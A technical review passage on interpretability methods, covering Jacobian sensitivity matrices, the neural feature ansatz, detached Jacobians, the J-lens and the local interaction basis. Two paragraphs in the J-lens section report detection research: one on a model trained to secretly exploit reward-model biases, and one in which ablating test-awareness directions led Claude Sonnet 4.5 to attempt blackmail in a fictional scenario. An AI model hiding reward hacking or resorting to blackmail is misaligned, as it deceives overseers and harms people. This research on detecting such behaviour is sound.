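Neither average shows how the response is spread over inputs. A direction whose derivative is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean squared derivative of 1, the same as a direction whose derivative is 1 on every input.

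### What the derivatives are of

The definitions don't specify which later values J refers to, and the choice can reverse the ranking of directions. Suppose the small network has one output, the third neuron minus the second, which equals x1 because the x2 terms cancel. With this output as the target, M is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so x1 is the top direction and x2 is null. If the target is the next layer instead, the layer responds more to x2 than to x1.

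| Target | Directions that count as relevant | What the choice also counts or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Next layer | Those that change any value in the next layer | Counts changes that later layers ignore or cancel |
| Final layer | Those that change the last activations | Counts changes that barely affect the output scores |
| Output scores | Those that change any score | Counts raising all scores equally, which leaves a language model's probabilities unchanged |
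| Loss | Those that change the error on the correct answer | Misses directions on inputs that the network already predicts well |

The last row follows from the chain rule. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the error, so a network that fits its data perfectly has loss gradients of zero, however strongly its outputs depend on the activations.

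In a transformer's residual stream, the Jacobian from one point to the next is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the block between them. Because of the identity term, a direction counts as relevant even if it has no effect on the block's output. Using only the block's output before it is added to the stream as the target removes this term, but then a direction that affects only later blocks counts as irrelevant.

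### Active subspaces

If the target is a single number f, such as the score for one class, J has a single row, the gradient of f. The sensitivity matrix is then the average gradient outer product, the mean of ∇f∇fᵀ. Before it was applied to neural networks, this matrix was used in the study of active subspaces, the subject of Paul Constantine's 2015 book on reducing the number of parameters a scientist must vary in a computer model.

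The idea applies to functions that depend on many inputs only through a few combinations of them. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) defines a function as having rank r if it can be written as f(x) = g(Ax), where A has r rows, or equivalently if its gradient stays within one r-dimensional subspace at every input. Any direction perpendicular to that subspace is null, meaning that moving the input along it does not change f.

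For example, let f be (x1 + x2)² in the small network. Its gradient is 2(x1 + x2) times (1, 1), so it always lies along (1, 1). With variances of 4 and 1, M is 20 times [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is for the direction (1, 1)/√2. The eigenvalue for (1, −1) is zero, which is correct because f doesn't change in that direction. The mean gradient is zero, so it gives no direction.

With more than one active dimension, M identifies the subspace but constrains the directions inside it less. Replacing the rows of A with combinations of them that span the same subspace, and adjusting g to match, leaves the function unchanged, so the function alone does not determine the rows. The eigenvectors of M are one choice of basis, which depends on requiring the directions to be perpendicular and on the distribution of inputs. So even when the subspace is right, each basis vector can mix several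 things that a person would name separately.

### The neural feature ansatz

If training made the singular vectors of W agree with the eigenvectors of M, analysts could skip the gradients and decompose the weights. A conjecture called the neural feature ansatz proposes a relation of this kind. It comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, and the final version appeared in *Science* as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024). In its current form, it states that after training

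WᵀW ∝ M^α,

where W is the weight matrix of any layer, M is the sensitivity matrix of the network's output with respect to the activations that W receives, and α is a positive power. The 2022 version had no power, which amounts to α = 1. Later work, such as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), uses α = ½. Raising M to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors, so every version implies that the right singular vectors of W are the eigenvectors of M.

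Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie. In the first layer, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85. For these comparisons, they subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones, so the correlations apply to the change in W during training.

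One of their experiments shows why such directions can be informative. They trained a network to detect lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy on new photographs, and the sensitivity matrix highlighted pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. The network did rely more on the eyes, as the matrix had indicated. This result was easy to interpret because each coordinate of the input is a pixel that a person can look at, whereas a direction in a middle layer has no such obvious meaning.

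The correlations are high partly because W appears on both sides of the ansatz. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) uses the chain rule to write M as WᵀKW, where K is the sensitivity matrix with respect to W's outputs before the nonlinear function. If K were the identity, the two sides would match for any weights, including random ones.

To measure how much this contributes, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task and replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The similarity between the two sides fell from 0.93 to 0.53. Training had therefore aligned the weights with the gradients, but the similarity was still 0.53 without that alignment. They also report high correlations in image networks and GPT-type language models, but part of those correlations may also be unrelated to alignment.

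Two matrices can have a high cosine similarity and still have different top directions. In the gated network, with the next layer as the target, K has 0.1, 1 and 1 on its diagonal. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and M is 0.97 when each matrix is treated as a list of four numbers, but their top directions are 12 degrees apart.

### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

The clearest positive result concerns deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no nonlinear functions. Tansley and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds exactly for the first layer of such a network, with α = 1/L for L layers, if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps and the initial weights are balanced. Weights are balanced when each layer's WWᵀ equals the next layer's WᵀW. If the initial weights are unbalanced, the result still holds in the limit when training includes weight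 decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

The power 1/L arises because balanced layers share the same singular values, and their singular vectors line up from one layer to the next. If each layer multiplies a direction by σ, all L layers together multiply it by σᴸ, so its eigenvalue is σ² in WᵀW and σ²ᴸ in M. In a network with five such layers, a direction that the first layer amplifies twice as much as another therefore has 32 times the effect on the output. Ranking directions by the first layer's singular values would give the right order but greatly understate the differences in their effect on the output.

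Nonlinear networks offer no such guarantee. Tansley and colleagues give a network with two ReLU neurons, one for x1 and one for x2, whose outputs are added. Each neuron is active when its input is positive, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. W is the identity matrix, so its singular values are equal and it favours no direction. But M is

¼ [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

whose eigenvectors lie at 45 and −45 degrees. No power of M is proportional to the identity. The example also counts against M as a source of interpretable directions. The function consists of two separate parts, one for each axis, and the eigenvectors of M mix them.

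Adding a third neuron that receives x1 + x2 but has an output weight of zero leaves the network's function and M unchanged. With W as the small network's weight matrix, WᵀW is now [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The ansatz therefore holds exactly with α = 1, but only because of a neuron that has no effect on the output.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an equation that they can prove. Let hᵢ be the activation vector that W receives on training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hᵢ, and let λ be the strength of the weight decay. If training has converged, so that the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero, then for n examples

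WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

The proof starts at convergence, where the weight decay term, λW, cancels the average gradient of the data loss with respect to W. Multiplying both terms by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives the equation. The proof requires nonzero weight decay and a layer that uses W only to multiply its activations, but it places no conditions on the rest of the network.

The right-hand side contains the activations hᵢ as well as the gradients, so the singular vectors of trained weights reflect both downstream response and the activations that the layer received during training.

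Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which their equation and the ansatz make different predictions. A network learns the function 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4. Nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 comes from a more varied set. At the common input, the derivatives with respect to x3 and x4 are zero, so M is concentrated almost entirely on x1 and x2. But the network must also fit the rare inputs, where the coefficient of x3x4 is 50 times that of x1x2, so it puts most of its weight on x3 and x4. After training, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the right-hand side of their equation and below 0.068 with M.

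This case is deliberately extreme. In ordinary networks trained on images of digits and objects, their equation generally matched the weights at convergence more closely than the ansatz did, but the ansatz often came close. They suggest a reason based on kernel machines, a simpler class of models that predict from the similarity between inputs. In these models, both formulas are sums over pairs of examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. For a task in modular arithmetic, the two formulas' pair weights were almost proportional. However, the equation matches the network's weights poorly for most of training, and the match improves sharply only near the end.

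The sensitivity matrix M is useful even in models without weight matrices. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed training a kernel machine, computing M from the gradients of its predictions, rescaling the inputs by a power of M, and repeating. The gradients alone supply the directions used for rescaling. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that this method averaged 85.10% accuracy on 120 tabular datasets, a modest gain over the 83.71% for the same type of machine without rescaling.

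### The detached Jacobian of a language model

Averaging over inputs may hide what a language model does with a particular text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead takes a single text and decomposes one matrix for each input token. These matrices come from what he calls the detached Jacobian, which differs from an ordinary Jacobian.

Most nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a linear function of the input by a factor that also depends on the input. Attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights, normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, and a gated MLP multiplies a linear term by a gate. Golden computes these factors for a given text, freezes them and differentiates the rest. The frozen model is linear, so multiplying each token's input vector by its Jacobian matrix and adding the results reproduces the final output vector.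 In tests on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the relative error was about one in a million at higher numerical precision and one in a thousand at lower precision, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

He then took the SVD of each matrix and looked up the tokens closest to the singular vectors. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Leading output directions matched "most" and "one", and in several models they matched words related to bridges and local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge. Some input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear relation to it. A few singular values were much larger than the rest. Golden also applied the method to successive layers and to their attention and MLP parts, and reports that concepts related to the prediction emerge across the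 layers.

The detached Jacobian describes how the model's output is made up from its input, with the factors that the input produced held fixed. It leaves out how a change in the input would alter those factors, including where each attention head attends, so these directions do not measure sensitivity. For example, x² can be written as x times x. At x = 3, freezing one factor gives 3x, which correctly returns 9 but has a slope of 3. The true slope is 6, so a small increase in x changes the value by about twice what the frozen version predicts. Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input, not near it.

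The near-perfect reconstruction is also weaker evidence for the singular vectors than it appears, because many matrices map a given vector x to a given vector y. One is the single-term matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖², whose output direction is y, so the token nearest that direction would naturally resemble the prediction. The word lists show that the frozen model's main directions relate to the text, which passes the weakest test of interpretability. But these directions do not supply a basis for the layer, because the matrices are different for every text.

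### Sensitivity directions in a neutrino model

The eigenvectors of a sensitivity matrix computed from a finite sample may reflect chance features of that sample. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, guard against this by keeping a direction only if it appears again in separate data. Their model, PolarBERT, is a transformer for IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light from neutrino collisions. It summarises each event in a vector of 256 activations. A small network, the direction head, uses only this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from.

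They scaled each activation to have a standard deviation of one, computed the direction head's Jacobian J for 8,000 simulated events, and averaged JᵀJ to obtain M. Because of the scaling, M measures the response per standard deviation. One eigenvector of M dominated. When they repeated the calculation on a separate set of events, the leading direction moved by only 5.6 degrees, whereas two random directions in 256 dimensions are typically about 90 degrees apart. It accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on the second set.

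Despite these figures, the shared direction captures little of the head's sensitivity on a typical event. Across events, the median share of sensitivity that lay along it was 0%, and the mean was 14.9%. The head's response was nearly flat for most events, and events with large derivatives contribute most to M, so a minority of highly sensitive events determined the leading direction. Replication on new data rules out sampling noise, but it cannot reveal this problem, because the new data contain the same kind of minority.

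The direction also had no clear physical interpretation. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoder features that they had matched to physical properties, such as an event's brightness and signal quality. None had a cosine similarity with it above 0.15 in absolute value. Its similarity with the first two principal components was 0.62 and 0.52, so it was related to the directions of greatest variance but distinct from them.

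They then trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of the direction head's error from the same 256 activations. Its leading sensitivity direction accounted for 78% of the total sensitivity and moved by only 0.4 degrees between the two sets of events. This time, it covered a median of 77% of each event's own sensitivity. It was also easier to interpret because it aligned most closely with the direction a linear model uses to predict the error, followed by the directions for event quality.

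The two heads respond differently to the same features. Removing a feature for bright, clean events changed the direction head's error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features. The same removal raised the uncertainty head's predicted error by roughly a third. Downstream response therefore depends on which computation uses the activations, and a layer that feeds several computations can have a different sensitivity basis for each.

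### Steps too large for a derivative

All these matrices are computed from derivatives, which can miss a neuron that responds only above a threshold. Derivatives can also overstate an effect. In the gated network, the first neuron has a derivative of one at x1 = 3, which predicts that lowering x1 by 3 would lower the output by 3. The output falls by only 0.44, because it reaches zero and stays there.

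Averaging over inputs helps with a flat region, as long as some inputs lie outside it. It does not help when the function oscillates rapidly within a small range. In an example from Tansley and colleagues, the output is 0.1·cos(100·x1) + x2, with x1 spread evenly between −π and π. The derivative with respect to x1 ranges from −10 to 10 and has a mean square of 50, while the derivative with respect to x2 is always 1. M therefore assigns 98% of the total sensitivity to x1. But no change in x1 can move the output by more than 0.2, so a model that ignored x1 would be nearly as accurate.

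Larger interventions in the neutrino model revealed an autoencoder feature that an average of signed derivatives would miss. The feature rises with an event's brightness. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set it to zero, the direction head's error grew by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. Raising the feature above its natural value also increased the error, so the average error was lowest at the natural value. A smooth curve has zero slope at its lowest point, so the mean derivative of the error would make the feature look as if it hardly mattered. They also moved the activations along the head's main sensitivity directions. This changed the predicted direction, which confirms that these directions have a causal effect, but the change differed from event to event and was not a simple operation such as a fixed rotation.

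A direct remedy is to measure the effect of finite steps. For a step of size s along v, one runs the rest of the network on h and on h + sv, then averages the squared difference between the outputs, divided by s². For very small s this equals vᵀMv. For larger steps the result also depends on s and on the sign of v, and no single matrix gives the result for every direction. There are therefore no eigenvectors to compute, and the experimenter must already have candidate directions to test. M can supply the candidates, and finite steps can show which of them matter over the range that the activations cover. The steps must stay within that range, since a very large one would test the network on activations that no real input produces.

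## The Jacobian lens: directions defined by their effect on output words

The eigenvectors of a sensitivity matrix are unlabeled, so a researcher who finds a direction that later layers respond to still has to work out what it represents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, started with the labels instead. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction in a middle layer that promotes the token most strongly per unit of movement, averaged over many texts. Each direction is therefore labeled with its token, but experiments are still needed to show whether the model uses it in its computation.

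### From an average derivative to one vector per token

The method treats each layer separately. Let hₜ be the residual stream at token position t in a chosen middle layer, and let zₛ be the final residual stream at position s. A small change in hₜ alters the final stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions too. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages the Jacobians ∂zₛ/∂hₜ that describe these effects:

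J = the average of ∂zₛ/∂hₜ over all positions t, all positions s ≥ t, and 1,000 texts.

Each text is 128 tokens long and resembles the model's training data. Averaging the derivatives over many texts is meant to isolate a direction's general tendency to promote a word, because a derivative taken on a single text would also reflect how the direction is used in that text.

The product W_U J has one row per vocabulary token. The row for token w is its J-lens vector, v_w. To read an activation h, one computes

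softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

and lists the tokens with the highest values. Here norm is the model's own final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Apart from the normalisation, the score of token w is the dot product of v_w and h. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

The small network with the gated first neuron illustrates the calculation. Let its three neurons play the role of the final residual stream, and let the vocabulary be "red", "green" and "blue", scored by the first, second and third neuron. W_U is then the identity matrix, and the J-lens vectors are the rows of the mean Jacobian:

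- red: (0.1, 0)
- green: (0, 1)
- blue: (1, 1)

The vector for "red" is short because the first neuron's gate is open on only 10% of inputs. For the activation (3, 1), the lens without normalisation gives scores of 0.3, 1 and 4. The network's actual outputs are 0.44, 1 and 4.

### What the definition guarantees

If we ignore the final normalisation, a small step along v_w raises the score of w on average over the texts used to compute J, but it may raise another word's score more. In the example, adding the vector for "red" to an activation raises the average score of "red" by 0.01 and that of "blue" by 0.1. A J-lens vector is a read direction, since its dot product with the activation gives the word's score. Researchers who add it to an activation also use it as a write direction, but the definition does not guarantee that it works as one.

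The definition also doesn't establish whether the model ever produces activations with a large component along v_w, or whether anything before the output responds to that component. The residual stream could carry the component to the unembedding matrix without any layer on the way responding to it, and only experiments can rule this out.

### More vectors than dimensions

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so the J-lens vectors are not a basis. They typically span the whole stream, and any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways. In the small network, (3, 1) equals 30 times the "red" vector plus the "green" vector. It also equals 20 times the "red" vector plus the "blue" vector.

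Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. They define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which they approximate with a greedy search. They concede that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary.

With k = 1, the J-space of the small network consists of three rays, one along each vector. The nearest point to (3, 1) is (3, 0), on the ray for "red", even though "red" has the lowest score. The ranked list and the decomposition can differ because a vector's length affects its score but not its ray. With k = 2, the J-space is the quadrant where neither x1 nor x2 is negative. The activation (−3, 1) lies outside it and has the J-space component (0, 1).

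In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space component accounts for little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the decomposition until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median position reached this point at about 25 vectors. Those vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than an equal number of random directions.

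Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas because several tokens can describe facets of one object, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A test with word lists supports this. When the model read unrelated words, only one or two of the words already read ranked highly in any single layer, and about six did across all the middle layers. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list ranked highly once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read.

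### Readouts from layer to layer

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens returns mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it often returns words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, it returns "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the last few layers, the lens switches to returning the token the model is about to output.

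The noise in early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing a word can describe, or that the lens fails so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but one experiment that doesn't use the lens suggests that the boundary is more than an artefact. They replaced a country name's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

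The researchers similarly checked the order in which words appear. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21 near layer 71 of Claude Opus 4.5, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only at the end. They altered each intermediate value by adding the difference between average activations for two values, a method that doesn't use J-lens vectors. Each alteration changed the answer at about the layer where the lens had shown that value.

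They also compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the J-lens ranked that word higher overall than the other two lenses did on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. The tuned lens came last because it tended to give the final answer from early layers onwards. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was the worst. A lens that predicts the output well may therefore be poor at identifying the intermediate steps.

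### Swapping one word's direction for another's

A readable list does not show that the model uses the directions, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation h. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant". They computed the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, swapped the two coordinates to get c′, and replaced h with h + V(c′ − c). The pseudoinverse accounts for any overlap between the two vectors, and the part of h perpendicular to both stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer about the web-spinning animal changed from 8 to 6.

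Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the answer for the substituted word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This counts against the explanation that the "spider" vector contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly.

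A single swap can also redirect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the size of the change. At the normal size, success ranged from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original word's vector was only weakly present, so the model may represent small numbers along other directions.

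These results don't show that J-lens vectors matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. For a fairer comparison, Gurnee and colleagues represented each concept by the difference between average activations, without using the lens. They split this direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped concepts along each part separately. The model had two tasks, which were to name an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and to answer two-step questions.

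| Swap along | Naming a chosen item (target in top five) | Two-step question (target ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component held only about 6–7% of the variance of the concept direction in the first task and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The naming result is less surprising than the two-step result, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that promote words. On the two-step questions, the swapped word is not the output, so the result is evidence that later layers compute with these directions. The last row suggests that the rest of the concept direction acts mainly by changing J-lens coordinates in later layers.

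### What continues to work without these directions

The model can also use information that the J-lens directions do not control. When the model was given a Spanish passage, replacing the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the language it named and led it to name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

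In another test, the model had to keep track of the number of characters in a line. When it only had to break lines at the right width, the lens showed almost no number words, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt required it to state the count, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count affects the output in both cases, so a quantity can have a downstream effect even when the lens shows almost no words for it.

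Removing the strongest J-lens directions also affected some tasks much more than others. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active vectors, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the unmodified model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

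Removing any large component could damage a model, so experiments need to control for the size of the change. One experiment asked a model to describe a person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone long out of touch. With the component removed, the model's text was detailed but resembled a log of events. Changes of the same size along other directions left the style close to normal.

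Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in humans as the broadcast of selected information to many brain processes.

### Connections with other weights

If many later components use J-lens directions, later weights should respond more strongly to them than to random directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fed a unit vector along each direction to the next MLP and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions along which the previous layer's neurons write produced outputs no larger than those from random directions.

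For each MLP neuron, the researchers found the direction that best matched its weights, choosing from equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The share of neurons whose best match was a J-lens vector rose from about 15% in early layers to 60–65% in the middle ones. Neurons read most strongly from directions aligned with the J-space early in the middle layers, and wrote most strongly to them later.

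The high output sizes may result partly from how the vectors are made. Each J-lens vector is Jᵀ times a row of W_U. Multiplying by Jᵀ tilts a vector towards the directions that later layers amplify most on average, and the next MLP is one of those layers. Random vectors multiplied by Jᵀ would therefore be a stricter baseline than random directions.

In an intervention on attention heads, Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that most strongly and faithfully copied J-lens vectors from one position to another, and set their outputs to zero. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after zeroing random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The selected heads therefore affect the J-space much more than ordinary prediction.

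In the first of the middle layers, the next MLP amplified some sparse autoencoder features even more strongly than J-lens vectors. These were the features whose J-lens readouts were concentrated on the fewest words. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

### Variants of the average

The definition of J involves several choices, and Gurnee and colleagues tested alternatives to most of them on Sonnet 4.5:

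- **Target layer.** Their default for this model takes derivatives of the stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. It recovered intermediate words slightly better.
- **Positions.** One variant counts only the effect on the present token and blocks attention between positions. Another counts only the effect on later tokens.
- **Attention.** One variant holds the attention pattern fixed, as the detached Jacobian does. This sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output when removed.
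- **Averaging.** They tried the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, and tried excluding unusual positions and texts.

The results were fairly similar across these choices, though all the variants averaged signed derivatives and labeled directions with single tokens. With ten texts, the lens already outperformed the logit lens and tuned lens, and more texts improved it modestly.

### Long words, context and large steps

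Many concepts have no single-token name, so the readout shows only a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail" or "phot" for "photosynthesis", and the reader has to guess the rest. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of which belongs to which. At some positions, the top words made no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

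To cover longer words, they built a related tool, the template lens, from activations alone. Claude wrote short passages for which a given word w was the natural continuation. Let μ_w be the average activation at the end of those passages, μ the average over all words, and C the activation covariance. The template for w is

(C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where λ is a small number that stabilises the inverse.

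Stein's lemma connects this formula with derivatives. If activations x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C, then for any smooth function g, the average gradient of g equals C⁻¹ times the average of g(x)(x − μ). If g is the probability that the model outputs w next, the average gradient is close to what the J-lens computes, and we can estimate the other side of the equation from only activations and the words that follow them. The match is approximate because real activations are not normally distributed and g depends on more than one activation.

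The J-lens did worse as a question's unspoken intermediate word grew from one to four tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at each length. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes skipped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. It learns which activations precede a word, and these may include directions that don't cause the model to say it.

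Because the J-lens uses a mean Jacobian, it misses any direction whose promoting and suppressing effects on a word cancel out across contexts. A direction that it does find can still have the opposite effect in some contexts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it. For a trip with croissants and the Louvre, for example, they asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the earlier middle layers barely affected the model's answers when it had to name the implied country. When it had to name a different one, removing the implied concept's vector made it wrongly name that concept about five times as often. Removing a different concept's vector by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. The "France" direction had therefore helped to suppress the word "France" when the model had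 to avoid it, the reverse of what the direction's average derivative implies. In the later middle layers, removing the vector made the word less likely on both tasks.

The swaps make much larger changes than the small steps a derivative describes, so their successes show that many directions keep their meaning over that range. The successes do not show that an effect grows in proportion to the change, and doubling the size of the swaps turned some failures into successes.

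### The lens as a measuring tool

The labels make the lens useful for examining unfamiliar models. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as multiplication problems. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or for the first model when they used the logit lens instead.

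The lens can also suggest a different interpretation of an autoencoder feature than its inputs do. One feature responded most to technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture, so it might be labelled "scientific writing", but its J-lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". On a fictional blackmail scenario designed to test the model, suppressing the feature reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. One could have predicted this effect from the J-lens words but not from the label "scientific writing".

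In the same type of scenario, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fictional", "simulation" and "fake". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. These directions pass the third test of interpretability because changing them altered behaviour in the way one would expect from their names. Even with the vectors removed, the model still refused on ethical grounds in most responses.

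Gurnee and colleagues warn against treating a clean readout as proof that a model has no harmful plan. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did, and a plan's main concept might have no single-token name.

### Reproductions and outside assessments

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the external commentary that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He considers the evidence overwhelming that models store some intermediate results in a form the lens can read. He thinks both the logit lens and the J-lens find this information, but the J-lens does so better. He expects the method to be useful but limited in practice, mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that researchers then test by other means. His group also found preliminary signs of tokens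 that describe a process instead of a topic. For example, when the model read ambiguous sentences, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" became active and seemed to influence how it processed them.

The software project *JLence* reimplemented the method from its written description for four smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Its derivatives matched the changes produced by small finite steps to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the code computes the intended matrix, but not that the model uses the resulting vectors.

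*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides Jacobian lenses for eight models, computed with the code that Gurnee and colleagues released. It pairs each lens with a variant that changes the rules for passing gradients backwards through the network, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on using the ordinary derivative.

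## How the local interaction basis is constructed

The local interaction basis (LIB) depends on both how a layer's activations vary and how the next layer responds to them. PCA depends only on the first, and the singular vectors of a weight matrix depend only on the second. LIB rescales the activations so that every direction has variance one, then takes the directions to which the next layer responds most. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived this procedure from a theory about a network's parameters (its weights and biases). They argue that networks are hard to interpret partly because of degeneracy, which means that many parameters can change without changing what the network computes. They expect a description of the network without degeneracy to be easier to understand.

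### Parameters that can change without effect

One source of degeneracy is linear dependence among a layer's activations. In the small network, three neurons receive x1, x2 and x1 + x2, so without a gate the third value always equals the sum of the other two. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies the three values by a, b and c. Changing these weights to a + t, b + t and c − t gives the same result for any t, so each neuron in that layer has one free direction in its weights.

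Linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer has a similar effect. Suppose the network's only output is the third neuron minus the second. The gradient of the output with respect to the three neurons is then (0, −1, 1) on every input. Changing the weights into the first neuron therefore doesn't affect the output, and neither does adding the same amounts to the weights into the second and third neurons.

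Degeneracy also arises when two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs. Both are linear on those inputs and output zero on all others. One can therefore add the second neuron's incoming weights to the first's and adjust the outgoing weights to keep the network's outputs the same. Attention heads that always attend to the same positions allow a similar exchange. Doubling a single ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the outputs unchanged. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses this example to explain why the absolute size of a weight or gradient is not always meaningful.

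The reason to expect a lot of degeneracy in trained networks comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A parameter w that adds w² to the loss can vary over a range of width 2√ε, so it contributes ½ to λ. One that adds w⁴ contributes ¼, and one with no effect contributes nothing. Twice the learning coefficient is therefore an effective number of parameters. The theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low learning coefficient and that these solutions generalise better.

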